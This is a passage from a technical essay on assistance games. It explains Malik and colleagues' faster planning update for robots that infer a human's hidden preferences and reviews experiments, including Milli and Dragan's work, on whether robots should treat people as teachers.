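Here $z$ is the observation. The plan's value at belief $b$ is $\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_\sigma(s)$, the average of the listed values weighted by $b$.

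Starting from a given set of follow-up plans, the work in one step back is proportional to the number of actions, so 27 choices take nine times as long as three. That alone would be tolerable. The trouble is that the set of plans also grows at every step. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, give the worst-case count. If there are $|\Gamma|$ plans for the turns that follow, then one turn earlier there are

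$$|A|\cdot|\Gamma|^{|Z|}$$

plans, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|Z|$ the number of observations. The exponent appears because a plan needs a follow-up for every observation.

With two ingredients and two recipes, the planner has 27 plans for the last turn and three possible observations. With two turns left, it has $27\times27^3=27^4=531{,}441$ plans, compared with $3\times3^3=3^4=81$ if it chose only among the robot's three actions. With three turns left, the counts are about $4\times10^{18}$ and 1.6 million.

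Most of these plans are useless. Value iteration can prune a plan if, at every belief, some other plan is better. Pineau and colleagues note that with clever pruning the number of plans often seems to grow exponentially with the number of turns, whereas the worst case is doubly exponential. But pruning also takes a lot of computation, because checking a single plan requires solving a linear program with a constraint for every plan in the set.

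### Calculating the human's reply

Most of the planner's options come from the human's decision rules. Malik and colleagues realised that the planner can calculate what the human will do instead of searching through these rules. The human knows $\theta$, so they have no uncertainty about the goal. And when the planner evaluates a robot plan, the table $v$ already shows how the robot will respond to each human action.

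Suppose the robot follows the plan $\sigma=(a^R,v)$. If the human takes action $a^H$, the robot continues with the plan $v(a^H)$. The planner works backwards, so it already has the $\alpha$-vector for this follow-up plan. It can therefore calculate the human's Q-value directly:

$$Q_H(s,a^H,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')\big]$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the states $s'$ that the two partners' actions could lead to.

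A perfectly rational human takes the action with the highest Q-value. Malik and colleagues' modified Bellman update includes this choice in the calculation:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_{a^H}Q_H(s,a^H,\sigma)$$

The planner now has to search only over the robot's plans. At each step it considers $|A^R|$ actions instead of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^R|$ combinations.

A small invented example shows the calculation. A sandwich takes three units of bread and one of tomatoes, and a soup takes one of bread and three of tomatoes. The counter is empty and two turns remain, so neither partner can waste a move. Under one robot plan, the robot makes bread now and on the next turn copies whatever the human has just done. Without discounting, the human's Q-values are:

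| Human wants | Make bread | Make tomatoes | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soup | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the human wants a sandwich and makes bread, the counter holds two units of bread. The robot adds another, the human adds tomatoes, and the sandwich is ready. If the human makes tomatoes instead, the robot adds more tomatoes and ruins the sandwich. The planner takes the highest value in each row and finds that the plan is worth 1 for either dish. This also gives it the right decision rule, bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, without checking all nine rules.

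Under a different plan, the robot makes bread on both turns whatever the human does. This plan is worth 1 if the human wants a sandwich and 0 if they want soup, so its expected value is 0.5 if the robot considers the two equally likely. The planner therefore ranks the copying plan higher.

### Why nothing gets lost

The shortcut works because the instruction for one recipe has no effect on what happens when the human wants another. For a fixed robot plan and a fixed arrangement of food, the expected value of a decision rule is a sum with one term per recipe. Each term depends only on the instruction for its own recipe, so the planner can maximise the terms separately:

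$$\max_{\delta^H}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q_H\big(\theta,\delta^H(\theta)\big)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\max_{a^H}Q_H(\theta,a^H)$$

With two ingredients and six recipes, computing the left side requires comparing $3^6=729$ decision rules. The right side gives the same answer with only $6\times3=18$ Q-values.

An action's meaning still depends on the human's whole policy. If people who want soup start making bread, bread becomes weaker evidence for a sandwich. But a conditional plan fixes the robot's response to bread in advance, whatever the robot would then believe. When people who want soup change what they make, a different plan may be better, and the planner allows for this when it compares all the plans at the starting belief. Malik and colleagues evaluate each possible set of responses separately, so they don't need the fixed point that Fisac and colleagues had to find at every turn.

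Value iteration with the modified update provably finds an optimal policy for any assistance game. The update keeps the human's best action for each recipe at every backward step, so it never discards the best plan. The change also provably reduces the time and memory for a single step by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. With two ingredients, this factor is 9 for two recipes and 729 for six.

The planner can't use the same shortcut for the robot. A robot that can't tell whether the human wants a sandwich or soup has to take the same action in both cases, so its choice affects several terms of the sum at once. The shortcut depends on the human knowing everything the robot knows, and more. Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet (2020), in *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing*, studied a wider class of two-agent problems in which only one agent has access to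 what the other sees and does, and neither sees the full state of the world.

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extended the principle to longer chains, such as a convoy of automated vehicles in which each vehicle passes its information to the one behind. The planner starts with the least-informed player and works up. It can choose each player's action separately for every history that player might have seen and still find the best solution. The computation for each step is therefore proportional to the number of situations the planner has to consider, although that number can be very large.

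### A human who makes mistakes

The modified update also works for people who sometimes choose badly. The coordinator's original plan assumes that the human follows every instruction perfectly. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over the actions the human might take:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{a^H}\pi_H\big(a^H\mid Q_H(s,\cdot,\sigma)\big)\,Q_H(s,a^H,\sigma)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the human model, which turns Q-values into probabilities. It can be the Boltzmann model, the only one Fisac and colleagues' method allowed, or a model of someone who picks the best action except for an occasional random slip. The only requirement is that the probabilities depend on Q-values that account for the robot's later responses.

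In the invented example, a Boltzmann human with $\beta=5$ who wants a sandwich makes bread with probability $e^5/(e^5+2)\approx0.99$. If that person makes no mistakes on the last turn, the copying plan is worth 0.99 instead of 1, and with $\beta=1$ it is worth 0.58. The planner can then compare plans by how well they work with a partner who makes mistakes.

### From minutes to a tenth of a second

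Malik and colleagues first compared the two updates in exact value iteration with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Standard update (seconds) | Modified update (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 394.546 | 0.111 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.219 |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.307 |

With three recipes, the modified update is about 3,500 times as fast. The theorem about a single step gives a factor of only 27, but the speedup compounds because each step starts from a much smaller set of plans. The number of plans also explains the memory failures. With four recipes, the planner has 243 choices per turn, which makes $243^4$, or about 3.5 billion, unpruned plans two steps from the end. The computer had 16 gigabytes of memory, less than five bytes for each plan. With the modified update, there are 81 such plans regardless of the number of recipes. Adding recipes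 only lengthens each plan's list of values, which is consistent with the slow rise in the times.

Extra ingredients are harder to handle than extra recipes. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. A new ingredient gives both partners another action. It also gives the robot another possible observation, which increases the exponent in the number of plans. With the modified update and $n$ ingredients, the number of plans two steps from the end, before pruning, is $(n+1)^{n+2}$. This is 81 for two ingredients, 1,024 for three, and about 134 million for seven. Kitchens of that size need approximate methods even after the decision rules are removed.

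### Larger kitchens

Malik and colleagues adapted two well-known approximate methods. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Pineau and colleagues developed, looks for good plans at a limited set of beliefs instead of at all of them. It keeps at most one plan for each stored belief, so the number of plans no longer explodes. The method gradually adds beliefs that the robot could reach, which improves the solution for as long as there is time to continue. The error is at most

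$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\epsilon_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards and $\epsilon_B$ is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest stored one. Malik and colleagues prove that the same bound holds with their update. It is a loose bound. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, it guarantees an error below 0.1 only if every reachable belief is within 0.00025 of a stored one.

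In practice the method did much better than this. Given an hour, standard and adapted PBVI both reached the maximum value of 0.9025 with three and four ingredients. This equals $0.95^2$, so it is probably the discounted value of guaranteed success two turns away. With five ingredients, standard PBVI found only a plan with value 0, while the adapted version reached the maximum with five, six and seven. In a test with four recipes, the adapted version reached 0.679 and the standard one 0.451. These are about three quarters and one half of 0.9025, as expected from plans that succeed for three and two of the four recipes.

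The other method, POMCP, simulates many games and averages their results. It builds a tree of actions and observations, and spends most of its simulations on promising actions while still trying those it has tried less. It handles huge numbers of states well because it samples them instead of listing them, but it has to try every action many times. With seven ingredients and two recipes, 30,000 simulations allow an average of about 59 tries for each of the planner's 512 opening choices. If the planner chooses only among the robot's eight actions, each gets an average of 3,750 tries.

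In POMCP, the planner can't calculate the human's Q-values exactly because it never has the complete value of a plan. Malik and colleagues therefore keep a running estimate of these values for each recipe at every point in the tree, and use the estimates to choose the simulated human's actions. They prove that the resulting values approach the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows.

They compared this version with ordinary POMCP and with FV-POMCP, a variant for teams whose members can observe one another. With two recipes and 30,000 simulations, the adapted version did best at every number of ingredients. Ordinary POMCP did poorly above four ingredients. FV-POMCP did better, but its results varied widely, and only the adapted version could solve the kitchens with six and seven ingredients. With four ingredients and four recipes, the average values were 0.631 for the adapted version,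 0.511 for FV-POMCP and 0.429 for POMCP. The reported spreads were between 0.12 and 0.22, so the ranges overlap. This is weaker evidence of an advantage than the exact comparison, where one method finished in a fraction of a second and the other ran out of memory.

### A rover on Mars

To check that the gains weren't limited to cooking, Malik and colleagues also adapted RockSample, a standard POMDP test problem in which a rover collects rocks on Mars. The human knows the reward parameter $\theta$, a list of values for each type of rock, but the rover does not. The human drives the rover during working hours, and it drives itself for the rest of the day. Each rock can be sampled only once.

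An action in this game is a whole stretch of driving. If each partner drives one step at a time, the human has four actions and the rover five, because the rover can also wait. If the rover can drive up to two steps, it has 13 actions. The planner's joint action space again depends on how many versions of $\theta$ it considers. With ten possible lists of rock values, the space would contain $4^{10}\times13$, or about 13.6 million, pairs of a decision rule and a robot action.

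On a 5-by-5 grid with four rocks, ordinary POMCP and FV-POMCP ran out of memory almost immediately once the rover could drive more than one step. The adapted version solved the problem within two hours with two steps for each partner. Malik and colleagues describe its solution as optimal, although POMCP guarantees this only as the number of simulations approaches infinity. The test shows that the method can handle a different kind of preference, but the grid is tiny.

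### What remains hard

Removing the human's decision rules still leaves the robot with a hard planning problem. In Fern and colleagues' model, where the human's policy is fixed and so there are no decision rules to remove, this problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has only one possible outcome. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time.

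Fern and Tadepalli prove guarantees for simple helpers in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, but these hold only if the human can easily ignore useless actions. The guarantees don't apply in this kitchen because the human can't ignore an unwanted unit of tomatoes in a sandwich.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a game with a single exchange can be hard. The human sees the preference and acts, and then the assistant responds. The paper uses the same shortcut as Malik and colleagues, calculating the human's best action for each preference under a given assistant policy. That still leaves the assistant's policies to consider, each of which specifies a response to every human action. There are 27 such policies if both partners have three actions, but $8^8$, or nearly 17 million,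 if both have eight.

No efficient method can always find a good policy among these, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Suppose the human's actions serve only as signals, and each response by the assistant would satisfy a certain group of preferences. If the human has five signals, the assistant can use at most five different responses, and it should choose the five that together satisfy the most preferences. This is the maximum coverage problem, for which it is NP-hard to guarantee more than $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible result, so the same limit applies to assistance games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning methods that approach the 63 percent level over many rounds. They treat each round as a separate exchange and leave long interactions with a fixed preference, such as cooking a meal, as an extension.

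The modified update also needs a short list of possible preferences. It removes the exponential growth with the number of recipes, but the planner still has to calculate the human's best reply for every recipe on the list. This is fine for six recipes. If a preference consisted of 20 independent yes-or-no choices, the list would have more than a million entries. Someone building a house in Minecraft could want far more things than that, and such cases need a different approach. Malik and colleagues suggest combining their update with methods that use the robot's ability to see everything except $\theta$. This would make the robot's beliefs simpler to represent, but it wouldn't shorten the list.

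Finally, the human in these calculations knows the robot's plan, including how it will respond to each ingredient. In the invented example, someone who expects the robot to copy them should make bread for a sandwich. But a person at the counter hasn't seen the plan and has to guess what the robot will do.

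## Sandwich or soup: what simulated and real partners do

Malik and colleagues used their faster method to solve the kitchen task and see how the best pair of partners behaves. They compared this pair with an IRL pair, made up of a literal human and a literal robot. With three ingredients, the best pair made the right dish every time, for every number of recipes the researchers tested, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

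The human's first move accounts for much of the difference. In the two-recipe game, the dishes are the sandwich (one meat, two bread) and the tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). The robot starts with meat in both pairs, since both dishes need it. The two humans start differently:

| Human wants | Literal human's first move | Pedagogic human's first move |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | meat or bread, at random | nothing |
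| Soup | meat, bread or tomatoes, at random | tomatoes |

The literal human picks at random because someone cooking alone can add the ingredients in any order. Suppose this human makes bread. People who want a sandwich do so half the time, and people who want soup do so a third of the time. A robot that began undecided now believes in the sandwich with probability

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/3}=0.6$$

If it acts on that belief, anyone who wanted soup and happened to start with bread goes without it.

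A pedagogic human who wants soup makes tomatoes, the one ingredient that a sandwich doesn't need. One who wants a sandwich waits, which would only lose them a turn if they were cooking alone. With two turns, the length that Malik and colleagues later used with real people, the partners have four moves between them. Soup takes four units, so a human who wants soup can't skip a move. A sandwich takes three, so the human uses the spare move to show the robot which dish to make. On the next turn each partner adds a unit of bread, and the sandwich is ready.

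Starting with bread would finish the sandwich just as quickly. But bread is also a sensible start to a soup, so the robot can infer a sandwich from it only if everyone who wants soup can be counted on to start with tomatoes. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, a pause was informative almost entirely because of what the partners expected of each other. Here a pause is somewhat informative even without those expectations, because there are few moves to choose from.

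### When the partners expect the wrong thing

In that comparison, each robot worked with the kind of human it expected. Malik and colleagues then mixed the pairings, in a task with three ingredients and four recipes. They simulated four kinds of human (pedagogic or literal, each in a rational and a Boltzmann version) and trained one robot to expect each kind. The table gives the proportion of games that ended with the right dish.

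| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects pedagogic, rational | Robot expects pedagogic, Boltzmann | Robot expects literal, rational | Robot expects literal, Boltzmann | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Pedagogic, Boltzmann | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Literal, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Literal, Boltzmann | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
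| Average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 | |

The averages range from 0.41 to 0.94 depending on the human, but only from 0.66 to 0.77 depending on the robot. In this kitchen, replacing a literal human with a pedagogic one adds about 37 percentage points on average, roughly seven times the gain of about five points from training the robot to expect teaching. Nearly all of that smaller gain arises because the robot that expects a literal Boltzmann human does badly.

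A rational pedagogic human succeeded every time, even with a robot that expected a rational literal one. In Fisac and colleagues' soup episode, by contrast, the robot's interpretation alone determined whether the team succeeded. The teaching moves in this kitchen are probably clear enough for a robot that doesn't expect them, since tomatoes rule out a sandwich whether the robot assumes the human is literal or pedagogic.

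Mistakes also do less harm when the human teaches. Switching to Boltzmann behavior lowers the average by less than three points for a pedagogic human and by 29 points for a literal one.

The robot that expects a literal Boltzmann human failed in a quarter of its games with a perfect teacher, presumably because it had learned to treat clear signals as possible accidents. With the human it expected, it did better than the other robots but still made the right dish less than half the time. Smaller differences in the table, such as 0.74 against 0.70, may be due to chance. The reported spreads, often around 0.45, don't show whether they are, because they describe single games that either succeed or fail.

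This result is mixed for robot designers. They can choose the robot's model of the human, which mostly made little difference here, but they can't choose whether the human teaches. A wrong model can also do more harm than it did here. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* mentions doubts among alignment researchers about pragmatic robots, which may be more sensitive to whether people intend to teach.

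In a follow-up, Malik and colleagues replaced the rational and Boltzmann humans with ten policies. These used five ways of choosing: perfectly rational, Boltzmann with $\beta=1$ or $\beta=5$, and picking the best action except for a random choice 10 percent or 1 percent of the time. Each came with and without a bias towards waiting, an extra reward of 0.25 for every wait. The bias is a good test because waiting can carry a message in this kitchen, so a human who simply likes waiting may send the robot a message they don't mean. Teams with a pedagogic human still did much better, and the human's flaws hurt them less.

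### Twelve people and two robots

To explore whether real people teach like this, Malik and colleagues ran what they call a very preliminary pilot study. Twelve people aged 18 to 25, ten men and two women, cooked on a computer with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal. The researchers balanced the order in which people met the robots.

Each game had three ingredients and two steps. The robot moved first, and the person saw its move before choosing. Two steps were too few for the person to finish alone, so they had to make progress on the dish and inform the robot at the same time. The number of possible recipes ranged from two to five. Each person played eight games, one with each robot at each number of recipes, for a total of 96 games.

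Across all the games, the pragmatic robot did only marginally better ($p=0.08$, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8 percent of the time). But its advantage depended significantly on the number of recipes ($p=0.002$). The robots succeeded about equally often with two, three or four recipes, but the pragmatic robot did much better with five. The study's main objective result is this advantage with five recipes, which comes from twelve games with each robot.

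Participants rated the pragmatic robot higher than the literal one on fluency, contribution, trust, capability and predictability. Nine of the twelve found it easier to work with, and ten preferred it. One man found the literal robot easier but still preferred the pragmatic one because he felt more "understood". One woman said she and the literal robot had succeeded as often as they did only because some of the problems were so simple.

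The study has a serious limitation as a test of whether people teach without being prompted. The researchers told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could. This effectively invited people to teach the student, and the labels may have influenced the ratings too. Ten of the twelve participants had technical backgrounds, so they may have had an unusually good idea of how each robot would reason. A two-step game with a virtual robot also has few of the distractions of a real kitchen, and Malik and colleagues suggest that the short task may have made teaching easier.

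Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One said she was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" whichever robot she had. Malik and colleagues think these remarks suggest that people tend to teach anyone who is learning. If the remarks are accurate, the advantage at five recipes must come from how the pragmatic robot interpreted people's moves. In the simulations, however, a rational teacher did just as well with a robot that expected a rational literal human. Perhaps a fifth recipe makes more moves ambiguous to a literal robot, or perhaps people treated the "student" differently without noticing, but twelve games per robot are too few to tell.

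### Teaching without being asked

People signal to one another in joint tasks. *Joint Action*, a review of research on how people coordinate, describes experiments in which a leader knew the target of a movement and a follower didn't. Leaders raised their hands higher than usual or exaggerated their grip, which made the target easier to recognise.

Signals like the wait in the kitchen take extra effort, but others do not. In *Guiding Inference*, Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023) proposed that people often signal their goals through efficient actions alone. Making tomatoes for soup is one such signal. If they are right, people should adopt the soup signal more readily than the sandwich signal, which looks like idleness.

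Instructions make a large difference to how much people signal. In *Showing versus Doing*, first published in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people online to move to one of three goals on a grid. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The other had to show a partner where the goal was, and earned a bonus based on how well the partner then did. For two of the goals, one way of arriving distinguished the goal more clearly from the others. The showing group chose that way in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group, even though reaching the goal already revealed it. The partner learned only from the recorded moves, so the two never worked together, but the gap suggests how much Malik and colleagues' "student" label could have mattered.

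Later research with robots often prompts people just as directly. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) had people watch videos of a robot learning a task and asked how they would help it learn better. The answers show how people think about teaching, but not whether they would teach while trying to finish a task themselves.

In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) gave 279 participants a joint task that more closely resembled working together in a kitchen. The participant played a worker walking to one of several stations, and an AI "fetcher" had to work out which station it was and bring the right tool. The score was the number of steps until the two met there. Whenever the worker moved away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05, then rescaled all the probabilities. It headed for a station once the probability passed 0.95. With two equally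 likely stations, a single step away from only one of them raises the other's probability from 0.5 to 0.952, which is enough for the fetcher to set off.

Of the participants who could not see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, 40 percent stressed signalling their destination early when they described their strategy. Of those who could always see these beliefs, 49 percent mentioned deliberately trying to influence the fetcher. This is better evidence than the pilot's remarks because there were far more participants and no robot was labelled "student". However, participants had been asked in the task description for a path that was easy for the fetcher to interpret. The percentages also come from people's own accounts, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. Seeing the fetcher's beliefs didn't reduce the number of steps, so the extra efforts to influence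 it had no measurable benefit.

People may also stop choosing informative signals when the reasoning gets harder. In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025) analysed the choices of 21 students in a game first presented in 2021. A student who knew which of five objects was the target could walk to it or send a helper one word, such as "circle" or "purple". The helper was a program, but the students believed it was intelligent. In the simpler trials, a barrier sometimes made a second circle harder for the helper to reach, so "circle" clearly meant the target. Students chose that word 91 percent of the time in those cases and 77 percent when the barrier was elsewhere. In the harder trials, the word still fitted two nearby objects, and moving the barrier made no significant difference (65 and 63 percent). The signals were words,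 not cooking moves, but the result supports Malik and colleagues' worry that people may not teach as well in longer or more complicated tasks.

The clearest case of people teaching an artificial partner without being told to involves children. *Spontaneous Interactions with a Virtually Embodied Intelligent Assistant in Minecraft* (2017) observed 18 school-aged players with an agent that appeared to learn from what they did but was secretly controlled by a person. The players came up with nine main ways of interacting with the agent and teaching it, four through the game's controls and five by typing. But a designer can't learn from a list of methods how often people would teach an agent, or whether they would accept a slower route to their own goal to do so.

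None of these experiments measured how often people in a shared task choose a less efficient move to inform a robot without being asked to be clear. In the simulated kitchen, the success rate was above 90 percent when the partner did this and 70 or 40 percent when the partner did not.

Robot designers can also try to encourage users to give more informative inputs. Assistive robot arms usually assume that users point the joystick straight at their goal, which is a literal human model. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) has the arm adjust its motion to demonstrate more informative inputs that users can copy. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) starts from the idea that people steer differently once the arm shows them what it has learned.

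Other researchers would rather not depend on people's willingness to teach. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) argues that people often can't or won't communicate with a robot during a task, and has the robot choose helpful actions that lead people to reveal their goals. A person can then reveal the dish just by cooking. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) has the same aim.

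## Coloured tiles: when the robot misjudges whether it is being taught

Some people teach a robot while they work and others just do the task, and the robot may not know which kind of person it is watching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for the robot to mistake a teacher for someone who is not teaching, or the reverse.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk past a lawn. The robot knows that the pavement is always fine to walk on, but not whether the grass is. If the grass is fine, a literal human is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is fine. If the grass is off limits, both humans keep to the pavement.

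Suppose the robot starts out undecided and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot's belief that the grass is off limits rises to

$$\frac{1}{1+1/2}\approx 0.67$$

A pragmatic robot (Milli and Dragan call it a pedagogic robot) becomes certain that the person is not happy with the grass, because a teacher who was happy with it would have used it. Each robot makes a different error when paired with the wrong human. A literal human who is happy with the grass still takes the pavement half the time, and the pragmatic robot then wrongly rules out the grass. When a pedagogic human keeps to the pavement, the literal robot still gives a one in three chance that the grass is fine, even though the person has sent the clearest message they can.

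How much these errors matter depends on what the robot does next. Say it has to fetch a ball from across the lawn, with these invented rewards:

| Robot's route | Grass is fine | Grass is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across the lawn | 6 | −6 |
| Over one corner | 4 | −1 |
| Pavement only | 0 | 0 |

If the person walked on the grass, both robots go straight across. If the person took the pavement, the literal robot cuts the corner, which is worth 2/3 on average given its belief, and the pragmatic robot stays on the pavement. Averaged over the two possible preferences, the four pairs earn:

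| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 3 | 2.5 |
| Literal human | 1.5 | 2 |

### A proof in three lines

The order of these four numbers is no accident. Call the literal human and robot $H_0$ and $R_0$, the pedagogic human $H_1$ and the pragmatic robot $R_1$, and write $U_{ij}$ for the payoff that $H_i$ and $R_j$ share. For example, $U_{10}$ is what a pedagogic human and a literal robot earn together. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff,

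$$U_{11}\ge U_{10}\ge U_{00}\ge U_{01}$$

The proof needs two definitions. A robot's policy is a best response to a human if no other robot policy would earn more with that human. $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, and $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. A human's policy is an improving response to a robot if it earns at least as much with that robot as the human's previous policy did. $H_1$ is an improving response to $R_0$. Then:

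1. $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, so $U_{11}\ge U_{10}$.
2. $H_1$ is an improving response to $R_0$, so $U_{10}\ge U_{00}$.
3. $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so $U_{00}\ge U_{01}$.

The assumption about the human is only that their teaching doesn't make things worse with a literal robot. They don't have to teach well, or even rationally. The assumption could still fail if, for example, someone walks in circles on the grass to stress that it is fine to walk there, and a robot that expects efficient walking learns nothing from this. The teaching might also take so long that the task suffers.

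The assumption about the robot is much stronger. To compute a best response, the robot needs an exact model of how each kind of human acts, including their mistakes, and of how common each preference is. It also needs enough computing power to find the best policy. A real robot has only an approximate human model, so the first and third inequalities can both fail to hold.

Where the ranking holds, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. But a designer chooses only the robot, so the ranking isn't enough to decide which one to build. That choice depends on how much each robot loses by misjudging a person. On the lawn, both lose 0.5, so the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than half of the people teach. In other games, either robot may lose more than the other. The ranking does show that the literal robot has the better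 worst case. On the lawn, it earns at least 2 with either kind of human, while the pragmatic robot may earn only 1.5.

### Eight ways to colour a floor

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on routes that people had taken in the second experiment of Ho and colleagues' *Showing versus Doing*. Sixty people took part, two of whom were excluded from the analysis because of missing data. They moved across a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, giving $2^3=8$ possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe, and each played all eight versions. One group earned a bonus only for their own points. The other group was also told that another person would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that this learner's points would count towards their bonus.

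The first group took efficient routes, while the second went out of their way to step on safe colours. On average, the second group revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the first, and they visited a greater variety of coloured tiles. The two groups earned about the same number of points. Extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty here, so people gave up much less to teach than they did by skipping a turn in the kitchen.

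For their robots, Milli and Dragan took human models from a follow-up study, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The literal human is the usual Boltzmann one. The pedagogic human also chooses by Q-values, but with a bonus added to the reward at each step:

$$r'=r+\kappa\,\big(b_{t+1}(\theta)-b_t(\theta)\big)$$

Here $b_t(\theta)$ is a literal robot's belief in the true reward function at step $t$, and $\kappa$ sets how much the human cares about teaching. A loop over purple tiles earns a bonus as long as it keeps raising this belief. The follow-up study chose the models' settings so that simulated routes looked like human ones.

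Each robot watches a route, updates its belief over the eight reward functions at every step, and then names the most probable one. The table ranks the pairs by how often the robot is right, from best to worst.

| Place | Order in theory | Order with real people's routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | Teaching group, literal robot |
| 2 | Pedagogic human, literal robot | Teaching group, pragmatic robot |
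| 3 | Literal human, literal robot | Non-teaching group, literal robot |
| 4 | Literal human, pragmatic robot | Non-teaching group, pragmatic robot |

As the theory predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with teachers than the pragmatic robot did with people who were not teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when people were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, so the pragmatic robot had no detectable advantage with the people it was designed for. It did have an advantage with simulated humans who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem must lie in how real teachers differ from the model.

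### Part-time teachers

Milli and Dragan suspected that people who try to teach do so only some of the time, so they checked which model fitted each participant better. The literal model fitted better for 89.7 percent of the non-teaching group, but the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70 percent of the teaching group. When they simulated a population in which 70 percent of people taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

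They also tried a model in which a person can switch between teaching and not teaching at every step:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s,\theta)=\alpha\,\pi_{\text{pedagogic}}(a\mid s,\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{literal}}(a\mid s,\theta)$$

For the teaching group as a whole, $\alpha=0.5$ fitted best. Even a mixture with $\alpha=0.01$ or $0.99$ fitted far better than either pure model, probably because one step that a pure model treats as nearly impossible can ruin its fit to a whole route. Individual estimates of $\alpha$ varied a lot and fell roughly into two clusters. This variation between people reduced the pragmatic robot's accuracy more than the mixing did. The robot was right 97 percent of the time with simulated people who all had $\alpha=0.5$, but only 90 percent of the time when they varied as much as the real people.

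This accounts for only part of the result, because at 90 percent the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that real teachers also depart from the model in unidentified ways, and that the literal robot is more robust to those too.

### Better predictions, no better guesses

Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate human model did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan tried the mixture, which predicts the teaching group's actions far better than the pedagogic model does. They suggest that, in general, a model that is better at predicting actions from preferences may be worse for inferring preferences from actions, which is what the robot has to do.

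They prove this with a small example, told here as a choice of routes. Three people have preference A, six have preference B, and each takes one of three routes. The robot can use either of two models.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with preference A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with preference B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models' probabilities for A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1's probabilities for B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
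| Model 2's probabilities for B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed proportions exactly, and it makes the nine choices four times as probable as model 2 does. Now let the robot infer each person's preference, starting from a belief of one half in each. Routes 1 and 3 give the preference away under both models, so only the three people on route 2 make a difference. With model 1, the robot gives each of them a probability of 1/2 of having their true preference, and the product is $1/8=0.125$. With model 2, it gives B a probability of 2/3 and A 1/3, and the product is

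$$\frac13\times\frac23\times\frac23=\frac{4}{27}\approx0.148$$

The worse predictor is therefore better for inference. (The paper misprints this last figure with an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the comparison.)

The example depends on the robot having the wrong prior. Twice as many people have preference B as A, which the robot doesn't expect, and model 2's error happens to compensate for this. If the robot started with a belief of 1/3 in A and 2/3 in B, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. In the tile experiment, each participant played every reward function once, so the robots' uniform prior was correct and a wrong prior cannot explain what went wrong. Much of what makes a route predictable may instead have nothing to do with the colours. A model might gain a lot of predictive accuracy by capturing people's habit of keeping to one side of the grid, and lose a little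 on the few steps that show which colours are safe.

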